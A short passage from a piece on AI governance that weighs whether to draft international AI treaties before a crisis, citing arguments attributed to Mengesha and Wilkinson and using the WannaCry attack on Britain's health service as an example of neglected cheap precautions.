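Waiting for a crisis could also mean acting too late. Once a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, no treaty can recall the copies. Mengesha adds that other industries learned to coordinate through repeated accidents, and that AI accidents may be too severe or too fast for that. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they want the preparation to start now. Drafting a treaty does not require rivals to agree on anything yet.

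A ready plan could still make politicians complacent, much as the existence of a pandemic board reassured Matt Hancock. It also cannot replace cheap precautions that work only if taken before a disruption. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited two months before the attack, but many organizations, including Britain's health service, had not installed it. The attack cost the health service £92 million.
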